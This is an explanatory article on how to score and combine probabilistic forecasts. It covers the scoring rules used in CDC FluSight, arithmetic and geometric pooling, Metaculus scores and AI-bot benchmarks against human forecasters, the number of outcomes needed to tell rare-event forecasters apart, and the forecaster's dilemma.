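Reich and colleagues accept that the modified score is not proper and could tempt a team to alter its forecasts if it wanted only the highest score. They say that the network did not do this. They also note that, with a score based on a single bin, everyone would have optimised their forecasts for the same goal.

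The public health argument is a good reason to publish the probability each forecast gave to values within half a point of the outcome, but not to rank forecasters by it. Bracher proposed ranking them by a proper rule and also reporting measures that are easier to interpret. Organisers could also score forecasts with the ordinary log loss on wider fixed bins, which is still proper, though a near miss across a bin boundary would then count as a miss.

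The CDC dropped the window in the next contest. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, it used the single-bin log score from 2019/20 onwards. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* links the change to Bracher's letter and the reply.

### The cap at ten nats

Neither version of the score could fall below −10 nats, so one probability of zero could not give a team a total of negative infinity. Under the early rules, a team that failed to submit a forecast also got −10.

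Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that a capped log score is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome has a small probability q. Reporting q contributes q ln(1/q) to the expected loss. Reporting zero contributes 10q, because the loss is capped at 10, but moving the probability q to the other outcomes lowers the expected loss on them by about q in total. Reporting zero therefore gives a lower expected loss when ln(1/q) is more than about 9, that is, when q is below about 1 in 8,100.

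This does much less harm than the window. A forecaster can gain at most about 0.00005 nats from one such outcome, so even 130 of them would add up to less than 0.006. But the level of the cap can affect the ranking. A team that hits the cap once in 200 forecasts adds 0.05 nats to its average loss, about as much as the gap between the fitted ensemble and the CDC's average. With a cap of 20, the same miss could add 0.1.

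### The weighted interval score

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the patterns of influenza-like illness and led hospitals to report admissions in a standard way. When FluSight resumed in 2021/22, its target was weekly influenza hospital admissions, and it evaluated forecasts with the weighted interval score. CDC now also collects forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits due to influenza.

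The new score was introduced partly because the format of the forecasts had changed. Bins work well for a percentage that stays between 0 and 13, but weekly admissions or deaths can range from a handful to thousands across places and weeks. During the pandemic, teams forecasting COVID-19 therefore reported a median and 11 intervals, which were meant to contain the outcome with probabilities from 10 to 98 per cent. These numbers alone are not enough to calculate a log score, because they do not give the probability of the exact outcome.

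For a single interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is the width u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the outcome y falls outside it. A narrow interval scores well if it contains the outcome, and the penalty is steeper for intervals that claim to be more reliable. The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median m:

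score = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast of admissions has a median of 100, a 50 per cent interval from 80 to 120 and a 90 per cent interval from 50 to 160, and 130 people are admitted. The median is off by 30, which contributes 15 when weighted by 0.5. The 50 per cent interval is 40 wide and the outcome is 10 above it, so it scores 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, which contributes 20 when weighted by 0.25. The 90 per cent interval contains the outcome, so it scores only its width of 110, which contributes 5.5 when weighted by 0.05. The total is 40.5, and dividing it by 2.5 gives a score of 16.2 admissions. If a forecast is a single number, the score is its absolute error.

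The weighted interval score is proper, unlike the modified log score, and it still gives credit for near misses. It rises in proportion to the size of a large error, so one bad miss cannot produce an infinite loss and no cap is needed.

Bracher and colleagues give an example in which log loss and the weighted interval score disagree. Forecast F predicts that about 60 hospital beds will be needed, and forecast G predicts about 80 with a narrower spread. The actual number is 190. F has the better log loss, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider spread gave the exact outcome slightly more probability. G has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) substituted these two interval scores for slightly lower ones in *Correction*. G was closer, and a hospital planning for its pessimistic scenario of 128 beds would have been better prepared than one planning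 for F's 118. If the number had been 205, both log losses would have been above 10 and the two forecasts would have had the same capped score.

Which ranking is better depends on how the forecasts are used. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the log score may be more appropriate when a single misguided forecast could do great harm, because it penalises such forecasts most. For hospital planning they favour a score that accounts for the distance between forecast and outcome, especially for new diseases, where the outcome is more likely to be far from every forecast.

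However, the new score is measured in admissions, so a 10 per cent error in a state with 5,000 admissions counts 20 times as much as a 50 per cent error in a state with 50. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) question scoring raw counts and examine transforming them first. On a logarithmic scale, the errors in the two states would be about 0.1 and 0.4 if both forecasts were too high.

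*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) reviews ten seasons, using the log score for the outpatient data and a log-transformed version of the weighted interval score for hospital admissions. No type of model was consistently best, and statistical models had an advantage on the outpatient data but not on hospital admissions. Ensembles did better overall, and the CDC's ensemble was among the best.

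## Averaging people's forecasts: arithmetic or geometric

The entry that beat the FluSight Network in 2017/18 combined human judgments. People usually have fewer scored forecasts than computer models do, so anyone combining their forecasts often has to start with equal weights. The remaining choice is whether to take an arithmetic or a geometric average.

Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Their arithmetic average is 0.55. The geometric average uses the odds, which are each probability divided by one minus itself, here 9 and 0.25. The square root of their product is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. This is the logarithmic pool of the two forecasts. Taking the geometric means of the probabilities, 0.424 for yes and 0.283 for no, and rescaling them to sum to one also gives 0.6.

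### The same gain whatever happens

Someone who knew nothing about the subject could toss a coin to decide which person to believe. Both averages have a lower log loss than the coin toss does on average:

| Forecast | Log loss if the event happens | Log loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two, chosen at random | 0.857 | 1.263 |
| Arithmetic average, 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.799 |
| Geometric average, 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 |

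As with the two river models, the arithmetic average gains 0.260 nats over the coin toss if the event happens and 0.464 if it does not. The geometric average gains 0.347 either way.

The gain is constant for any number of forecasters and outcomes. Let forecaster k have weight wₖ and give outcome j a probability of pₖⱼ. The geometric average gives it

gⱼ = c × Πₖ pₖⱼ^wₖ,

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides,

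−ln gⱼ = Σₖ wₖ (−ln pₖⱼ) − ln c.

The sum on the right is the forecasters' average loss, so the pool's loss is lower by ln c whichever outcome occurs. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the probabilities sum to at most one before rescaling, and c is at least one. c equals one only if all the forecasters with positive weight agree. In the example, c is 1/0.707 = 1.414 and ln c is 0.347.

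In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) proved that no other forecast guarantees as large a gain as the geometric average. The probabilities in each forecast sum to one, so any other forecast must give at least one outcome less probability than the geometric average does, and it gains less if that outcome occurs.

The average with the better guarantee can still have the higher expected loss. The arithmetic average, 0.55, has the lower expected loss if the event's true probability is below 0.575, and the geometric average does if it is above.

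The constant gain also lets forecasters collude. If a contest pays both people by their log scores, they can agree to both report 0.6 and cut their combined loss by 0.693 nats, whatever the outcome. Chun and Shachter had already shown that no proper scoring rule can prevent this on yes/no questions when everyone is paid by the same rule.

### Two directions of divergence

Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, showed that the arithmetic and geometric averages minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence in opposite directions. The arithmetic average minimises Σ wₖ KL(pₖ, r), the weighted average divergence from the individual forecasts pₖ to the pooled forecast r, as Sibson had found. The geometric average minimises Σ wₖ KL(r, pₖ), the weighted average divergence from r to the individual forecasts.

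The first criterion suits cases like the simulated river, where one of the forecasters is right and each forecaster's weight is the probability of being that one. Under the second criterion, the best pooled forecast is the one that, if it were right, would make the forecasters least wrong on average.

To prove the second result, write out the divergences and replace Πₖ pₖⱼ^wₖ with gⱼ/c:

Σₖ wₖ KL(r, pₖ) = Σⱼ rⱼ ln rⱼ − Σⱼ rⱼ ln(gⱼ/c) = KL(r, g) + ln c.

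Only KL(r, g) depends on r, and it is zero when r = g, so the smallest possible average divergence is ln c, which equals the guaranteed gain.

| Pooled forecast | Average divergence from individuals to pool | Average divergence from pool to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.352 |
| 0.6 | 0.281 | 0.347 |

Krüger considers this dependence on direction a drawback of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Brier score's divergence is symmetric, so the arithmetic average is optimal in both directions.

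The arithmetic average always exists, but the geometric average may not. If one person is certain of yes and the other is certain of no, the geometric means for yes and no are both zero, so they cannot be rescaled to sum to one. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (Vecer, 2026) describes a less obvious case in finance. A price's volatility can be determined by observing the price continuously, so two models with different volatilities have no possible price paths in common. The paper also relates the arithmetic average to betting. If each member of a fund judges it by the expected logarithm of its wealth under their own beliefs, the fund maximises the weighted average of these judgments by betting according to the arithmetic average of the beliefs.

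### Small probabilities and new evidence

The two methods differ most at small probabilities. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.5 have an arithmetic average of 0.255 and a geometric average of 0.091. If the first forecast is 0.0001 instead, the arithmetic average falls only to 0.250, while the geometric average falls to 0.0099.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, argue that the geometric average suits calibrated forecasters, meaning those whose probabilities match how often events occur. A calibrated forecaster needs strong evidence to give a very low probability but may give 0.5 with none. In their example with three outcomes, one person gives probabilities of 0.0004, 0.4998 and 0.4998, and another gives 0.4998, 0.0004 and 0.4998, so each has nearly ruled out a different outcome. The geometric average gives the third outcome 0.946, while the arithmetic average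 gives it 0.4998.

However, this result depends on how the question is asked. If the same people are asked only whether the third outcome will occur, both give it a probability of 0.4998, and the geometric average is also 0.4998. The arithmetic average gives the third outcome 0.4998 either way. With three or more outcomes, arithmetic averaging is the only method that keeps any forecast everyone agrees on and bases the pooled probability of each event only on the probabilities people gave that event.

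The geometric average has the advantage that updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same probability, a property Christian Genest studied in 1984. Suppose both people learn of evidence that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen than if it is not. Their odds rise from 9 and 0.25 to 27 and 0.75, and the geometric average of the odds also triples, from 1.5 to 4.5. The pooled probability is therefore 0.818 in either order. With an equally weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, updating first gives 0.696 and updating afterwards gives 0.786.

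This advantage disappears if the weights can change too. The first person thought the event likely, and so gave the evidence twice the probability that the second did. Because the first person predicted the evidence better, Bayes' rule raises their weight from 1/2 to 2/3, and the arithmetic average of the updated forecasts also becomes 0.786.

The geometric average of two bell curves with the same width is a single bell curve halfway between them. If the curves are centred on 0 and 4 with standard deviations of 1, their geometric average is centred on 2, a value both people thought unlikely. The arithmetic average has two humps. Machine-learning researchers often call the geometric version a product of experts, a name that *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) traces to work by Hinton.

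### A pooling method for each scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden match every proper scoring rule to a pooling method. A proper rule's entropy function is a dome over the possible beliefs, and the losses for a report are the corner heights of a flat sheet touching the dome at that report. Averaging the forecasters' sheets gives another flat sheet, whose corner heights are their average losses. This sheet lies above the dome without touching it, unless the forecasters all agree. The pooled forecast is the point where the sheet first touches the dome when lowered without tilting. Every corner drops by the same distance, so the pooled forecast's loss is lower than the forecasters' average loss by the same amount for every outcome.

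This amounts to averaging the slopes of the entropy function. For log loss the slopes are −ln rᵢ − 1, so the method averages logarithms and produces the geometric average. For the Brier score they are −2rᵢ, so it produces the arithmetic average. As in the river example, the arithmetic average gains 0.245 points of Brier score whether or not the event happens, while the geometric average gains 0.33 if it happens and 0.13 if it does not.

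The match between scoring rules and averages is a reason to choose both according to how much differences between small probabilities matter. The later version of *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* considers two weather models that put the probability of a major hurricane at 0.001 and 0.2. Officials might ignore a probability of 0.001, make serious preparations at 0.01 and order an evacuation at 0.1. The arithmetic average, about 0.1, would trigger the evacuation, while the geometric average, 0.016, would lead only to preparations. A consultant looking for close election races hardly cares whether a candidate's chance is 0.001 or 0.01, so the Brier score and the arithmetic average may be good enough. But the match does not show which average will have the lower loss in practice, even under the scoring rule matched to it.

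### Learning weights for the geometric average

The log loss of the geometric average is convex in the weights, so gradual adjustment can find the best ones. The derivative with respect to a forecaster's weight is that forecaster's log loss minus their expected log loss under the pooled forecast. Suppose the pooled forecast is 0.6 and the event happens. The forecaster who said 0.9 loses 0.105 nats against an expected 0.984, so their weight should rise. The one who said 0.2 loses 1.609 against an expected 1.055, so theirs should fall.

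For bounded rules such as the Brier score, Neyman and Roughgarden show that updating the weights by gradient descent after each outcome keeps the total loss over T forecasts within a multiple of √T of the loss from the best fixed weights in hindsight. Log loss is unbounded, which gives the geometric average a weakness that the arithmetic average does not have. Suppose one forecaster gives an outcome a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the other gives it 0.5, and it happens. With equal weights, the geometric average loses about 50 nats and the arithmetic average 1.386. Even if the second forecaster is perfect from then on, the geometric average can never make up its loss. An opponent who controls both forecasts and outcomes can always make the forecaster with more weight give a tiny probability to what happens, so no algorithm for choosing the geometric weights can guarantee a loss close to that of the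 best fixed weights.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every forecaster is calibrated. The opponent may choose how the forecasts and outcomes relate to one another, but an outcome to which someone gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ must then really have that chance, given the forecast. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights, and set each round's weights before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise the algorithm could pick weights that reproduce some other average.
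2. After the outcome, calculate the slope of the loss for each weight.
3. Raise each weight to the power α − 1, where α is a fixed number between 0 and ½. Add a small multiple of the slope and a common correction that keeps the weights summing to one, then convert back.

The multiple is proportional to 1/(√T ln T), and the algorithm reduces it if any weight becomes very small. The expected excess over the best fixed weights is at most a constant times √T ln T, so the excess per forecast shrinks towards zero as T grows. The constant grows with the number of forecasters and outcomes. For the arithmetic average, some methods have an excess that grows only with the logarithm of T, and they don't assume calibration.

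The result still holds if forecasters are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor. Overconfident people can easily break this condition.

### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Another problem with the arithmetic average is that it can be miscalibrated even when each person's forecasts are calibrated. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5 and two people each receive an independent clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each forecasts 0.8 or 0.2, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 0.8, the arithmetic and geometric averages are both 0.8, but the event happens with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941.

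| Forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| Either person alone | 0.500 |
| Average of the two, arithmetic or geometric | 0.429 |
| 0.941 or 0.059 when they agree, 0.5 when they differ | 0.374 |

Hora proved in 2004 that any mixture of two different calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting obtained a similar result for yes/no forecasts in 2010. In the yes/no case, a calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, equals the forecast's variance. Averaging two such forecasts with weights w and 1 − w gives a forecast whose covariance with the outcome is the weighted average of their variances. The average's own variance is smaller than this by w(1 − w) times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it varies too little to be calibrated. In the example, its variance is 0.061 and its covariance with the outcome is 0.09.

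For continuous quantities, the same fault makes the pooled forecast too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that arithmetic averaging tends to increase spread. This widening also helps explain why mixtures often work well, since many individual forecasts are too narrow.

Their main fix is to pass the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters the analyst fits to past outcomes. With both parameters equal to 3, this curve turns an average of 0.8 into 0.942, leaves 0.5 alone and turns 0.2 into 0.058, which is almost exactly the right correction for the two clues. For continuous quantities, the analyst applies the curve to the pooled probability of falling below each value, which can make the forecast narrower or wider. Meteorologists have also used a version that adjusts the spread of each forecast.

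A simpler correction, called extremising, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In the example, the right power is 2, which turns the average odds of 4 into 16. The correction is needed because the geometric average divides the evidence by the number of forecasters, but independent evidence should add up. If both people had seen the same clue, the right power would be 1.

No correction of this kind works for every group. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two see only their own cards, and each gives the third player a 0.5 chance of holding the king. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player certainly does. Any average of the two forecasts is 0.5, and raising odds of 1 to a power leaves them unchanged. Ideally people would share their information rather than their probabilities, but Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera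 thought this almost always impossible, partly because experts can't fully identify the basis of their opinions.

### Tests on Metaculus questions

A comparison of pooling methods on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus gave these average log losses:

| Method | More weight on recent forecasts | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, extremised away from 0.36 | 0.340 | 0.377 |
| Geometric, extremised away from 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.391 |
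| Arithmetic, extremised away from 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.399 |
| Geometric | 0.370 | 0.410 |
| Median | 0.381 | 0.418 |
| Arithmetic | 0.392 | 0.439 |

The geometric average beat the arithmetic one by 0.022 nats with recency weights and by 0.029 with equal weights. It also had the better Brier score (squared error), 0.116 against 0.122 with recency weights, even though that score is matched to the arithmetic average. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric average. Most questions had dozens of forecasters, and the median was 78 in an earlier version of the test on 847 questions.

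The extremised results benefit from hindsight, because the powers in the second and third rows, 1.5 to 1.6, are roughly those that gave the lowest loss on the same questions. The first row used a power based on theory, which approaches 1.73 for large groups, but its starting point of 0.36 is the share of these questions that resolved yes. In the earlier version, a power of 2.5 raised the geometric average's loss from 0.370 to 0.386.

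Critics of extremising point out that Metaculus forecasters were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction fitted to the old questions may not help with new ones. Underconfidence may also explain part of the geometric average's lead over the arithmetic one, because the geometric average is usually more extreme. When each average was extremised with its own best power, the geometric one was ahead by only 0.005 nats.

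Another variant used the geometric mean of the yes probabilities without rescaling it. It scored 0.368 nats in the earlier test, slightly better than the geometric average, apparently because it lowers every forecast and Metaculus users overestimated how many questions would resolve yes. The same calculation on the probabilities of no did worse, and the yes version lost its lead in a later rerun.

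Other evidence points the same way, but less consistently. In a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric average had a better Brier score than the arithmetic average or the median, and an extremised version did best. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, with 11 groups of four people answering 100 trivia questions, the two averages did about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 0.05 and 0.95, where the methods differ little.

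### One forecaster near zero

The Metaculus comparison used forecasts between 0.01 and 0.99, so it could not test the main danger of the geometric average, which is that one forecast near zero can dominate it. Suppose one expert gives a project a 0.1 chance of success and another gives it one in a billion. The arithmetic average is 0.05 and the geometric average is about 0.00001. If the second expert says zero, the geometric average is zero, and no prize could make the project worth attempting, whatever the first expert thinks. In a group of 100 where 99 say 0.1 and one says one in a billion, the geometric average falls only to 0.085.

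A calibrated expert would almost never be wrong about a one-in-a-billion chance, and would deserve this influence. But experts sometimes report such numbers straight from a model, without allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong. Leaving out poorly calibrated outliers or using the median limits how much these numbers distort the combined forecast.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic average. In its example, one expert gives a probability of 0.1, another gives 0.01, and the listener does not know which to trust. The arithmetic average is 0.055 and the geometric average is 0.032. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the arithmetic average is the correct probability, as in the simulated river. The case for the geometric average is better when both experts have weighed all the arguments and each holds part of the evidence.

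The time span of the question matters too. Suppose two experts put an institution's constant yearly chance of failure at 0.1 and 0.001. If we average these arithmetically and then work out the chance of failure within ten years, we get 0.404, but if we average the experts' ten-year chances, we get 0.331. The geometric average gives 0.100 by the first method and 0.121 by the second. If one expert is right, the arithmetic average of the ten-year chances is correct, because each year the institution survives makes the more optimistic expert more credible, which a single pooled yearly rate cannot reflect.

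## Two forecasters of a rare event: how many answers it takes to tell them apart

Averaging can combine the forecasts of two experts who disagree about a small probability, but only outcomes can show which expert is right. Suppose one forecaster gives every small bank a 1 per cent chance of failing within a year and another gives every bank 0.1 per cent. Log loss will eventually identify the better forecaster, but this may take hundreds of banks, and both must forecast the same ones.

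### Questions of unequal difficulty

Some questions have much more entropy than others, so even a perfect forecaster loses more on them. A forecaster who gives a fair coin its true chance of 0.5 loses 0.693 nats every time. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to an event whose real chance is 0.99 has an expected loss of 0.127, although a perfect forecast would have lost 0.056. The first forecaster's loss is more than five times as high, even though their forecast was perfect. If forecasters answer different questions, their average losses therefore depend partly on which questions they answered.

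Forecasters can exploit this by choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out the incentive for the Brier score, counting one squared error per question. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose real chance is between 0.1 and 0.9, even if they know that chance exactly. A forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 worsens it whatever happens. Log loss has the same problem. A forecaster with an average of 0.325 nats can expect to worsen it by answering any question with more entropy than that, which again means a chance between 0.1 and 0.9.

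### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus builds its two main scores on the log score, so higher is better. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the baseline score compares a forecast with equal probabilities on all the options. For a yes/no question it works out as

baseline score = 100 × (1 − log loss / 0.693).

A forecast of 0.5 scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. This puts questions with different numbers of options on a similar scale, but does not correct for entropy. A forecaster who correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5 on fair coin flips still scores 0, while one who gives 0.9 to events whose true probability is 0.99 averages 82.

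The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question:

peer score = 100 × (average log loss of the others − own log loss).

Because everyone is scored on the same outcome, the entropy cancels, and the expected peer score depends only on the divergence of each person's forecast from the real chance. If everybody says 0.5 about the coin, everybody gets 0. If the others correctly give the likely event 0.99, a person who says 0.9 has an expected score of −7.1.

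The peer score still depends on who else answers, and forecasters can gain little where everyone is nearly right. Sempere and Lawsen make this point about relative Brier scores. If the crowd gives an event 0.05, a forecaster who knows that it won't happen gains very little by answering, and may lower their average. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip such questions, but it rewards people for copying the crowd everywhere, because the crowd's average forecast scores better than its average member. Metaculus ranks people in tournaments by total peer score. A newer version of its *Scores FAQ* explains that many tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast at first to discourage copying.

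Metaculus also averages each score over the time a question is open, which matters for questions that can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the end. In its example, a worker has a 20 per cent chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5 per cent chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24 per cent this week and 5 per cent afterwards. If the average covered only the time until the question resolved, the honest forecaster would expect a baseline score of 36, and one who began at 99 per cent would expect 68. Metaculus instead gives a score of zero for the time between resolution and the planned closing date. The honest forecaster then expects 56, and the one who began at 99 per cent expects 48.

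### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus uses the same method to compare AI forecasting bots with its team of professional forecasters, the Pros. Both sides answer the same questions. The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference in their log losses, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

In the last quarter of 2024, the bots' baseline scores fell. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* attributes this to the organisers deliberately making the questions more uncertain, and describes peer scores as relatively unaffected by such changes. The bot team's head-to-head score against the Pros was −8.9, a deficit of 0.089 nats per question. Over 96 weighted questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −18.8 to 1, so the gap was not statistically significant.

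Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score for each season:

| Season | Bot team against the Pros | Significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots had almost caught up by 2026. In the summer season, ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points apart. If the two sides were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 per cent of the time. This implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing it to one point would take about 40 times as many.

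Comparisons among the leading bots are uncertain too. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the top ten had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, an analysis from July 2026, reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

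### One per cent against one in a thousand

It takes far more questions to get the same strength of evidence when the event is rare. When a bank fails, the forecaster who said 1 per cent loses 4.605 nats and the one who said 0.1 per cent loses 6.908, a difference of 2.303. When a bank survives, the second forecaster does better, but only by 0.00905 nats, so one failure counts as much as 254 survivals.

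If the real chance is 1 per cent, the first forecaster's expected advantage per bank is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141 nats.

If the real chance is 0.1 per cent, the second forecaster's expected advantage is

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.0067 nats.

A gap of 2.996 nats in total log loss is evidence of 20 to 1. Someone who started with equal confidence in both forecasters would then be 95 per cent confident in the leader. Dividing 2.996 by the expected gap per question gives the average number of independent questions needed:

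| The two forecasts | Real chance | Expected gap per question | Questions for evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.0811 | 37 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0141 | 213 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0067 | 445 |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 2,135 |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 4,470 |

Making both probabilities ten times smaller requires about ten times as many questions.

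These are averages, and a single record can mislead. If each of 100 banks has a 1 per cent chance of failing, there is a 37 per cent chance that none fails. The forecaster who said 0.1 per cent then leads by 0.905 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the wrong forecaster. With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4, one of them correct, the wrong forecaster would lead after 100 questions only about 2 per cent of the time.

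| Number of banks | Chance that the wrong forecaster leads if the real chance is 1 per cent | Chance that the wrong forecaster leads if the real chance is 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 200 | 13% | 18% |
| 500 | 4% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% |

The last column rises before it falls. It rises because, with up to 255 banks, a single failure puts the 1 per cent forecaster ahead, and a failure is more likely among 200 banks than among 100.

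No other scoring rule would make the test more powerful. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why, using the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933). If one of two forecasts is right, the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data, and the gap in total log loss is the logarithm of that ratio.

### When the questions are related

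The calculation assumes that banks fail independently of one another. In practice, a recession can make many banks fail at once. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100 banks fall into ten groups, and that the banks in each group always fail or survive together. The record then contains only ten independent events. Even if each bank's real chance of failure is 1 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that no bank fails and the wrong forecaster has the better score.

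If one group does fail, adding up the losses greatly exaggerates the evidence. The forecaster who said 1 per cent leads by 22.2 nats, which looks like odds of more than four billion to one. In fact, one event out of ten occurred, which favours that forecaster by only about 9 to 1. If the real chance is 0.1 per cent, this will happen about once in 100 such records, and the apparent odds of four billion to one will favour the wrong forecaster.

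Even a correlation of 0.2 between failures in the same group of ten gives the total gap 2.8 times the variance it would have with independent banks, so the 100 banks provide about as much evidence as 36 independent ones. One remedy is to ask for the probability of each combination of outcomes and score that as a single question, but this requires many more probabilities. Metaculus usually gives less weight to tournament questions that are highly correlated with others.

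### One answer can dominate, and rules can disagree

Suppose that the real chance of failure is 0.1 per cent and that one bank in 1,000 fails, as expected. The forecaster who said 0.1 per cent has a total loss of 7.907 nats, and the failed bank accounts for 6.908 of it, or 87 per cent. Although the forecasts are equally good however many banks fail, the average loss would be 0.0010 nats with no failures, 0.0079 with one and 0.0148 with two.

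A confident mistake has the same effect on ordinary questions. Suppose one forecaster gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 on 99 questions and 0.001 on the hundredth, while another gives it 0.95 every time. The first does better on 99 questions but has the worse average loss, 0.070 against 0.051, and almost 99 per cent of that loss comes from the one mistake. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent on yes/no questions, which limits the loss on any answer to 6.9 nats. But a forecaster who believes 0.01 per cent then has to report at least 0.1 per cent, and so gets the same score as one who believes 0.1 per cent.

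More data would reduce the influence of single answers, but it would not make all proper scoring rules agree. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and credit the point to a 2020 paper by Patton. The two bank forecasters provide an example. Suppose both are wrong, because the real chance is 0.5 per cent. Their expected losses above those of a perfect forecaster are:

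| Rule | Forecast of 1 per cent | Forecast of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0015 | 0.0041 |
| Brier score, one squared error per question | 0.000025 | 0.000016 |

In the long run, the first forecaster will have the better log loss and the second the better Brier score. The Brier score is better for whichever forecast is closer to the real chance in percentage points. Log loss depends more on ratios, and 1 per cent is twice the real chance while 0.1 per cent is a fifth of it.

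Which ranking is better depends on the decision. Suppose a depositor will move their money if the chance of failure exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, only the first forecast leads to the right choice. If it is between 0.5 and 1 per cent, only the second does.

### Judging only the disasters

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues list headlines such as "Dr. Doom", about an economist who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, Italian prosecutors put six scientists and an official on trial. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for manslaughter. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015, but the official's conviction stood, with the sentence reduced to two years.

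If we score only the banks that failed, the forecaster who said 0.1 per cent loses 6.908 nats per bank and the one who said 1 per cent loses 4.605. Someone who gives every bank a 99 per cent chance of failure loses only 0.010. Scoring only the disasters makes skilled forecasters look bad and rewards people who always predict disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

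Their simulation shows the same effect for a continuous quantity. Each observation comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and a variance of 2/3. One forecaster knows the mean. Another ignores it and always gives the overall distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third, called the extremist, knows the mean but adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Average log loss, all observations | Average log loss, only observations above 1.64 |
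|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Always gives the overall distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5 per cent of observations. This reversal is strongest when events are hard to predict. If the mean accounts for nearly all of the variation, the well-informed forecaster also does best on the extreme cases.

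Selecting cases by outcome makes a proper scoring rule improper. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that if the evaluator multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by multiplying their honest probabilities by the same weight and rescaling them to sum to 1. Scoring only the failures gives failures a weight of 1 and survivals a weight of 0, so the best report is certainty of failure. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that even sorting forecasts into groups by outcome, without discarding any, biases the evaluation.

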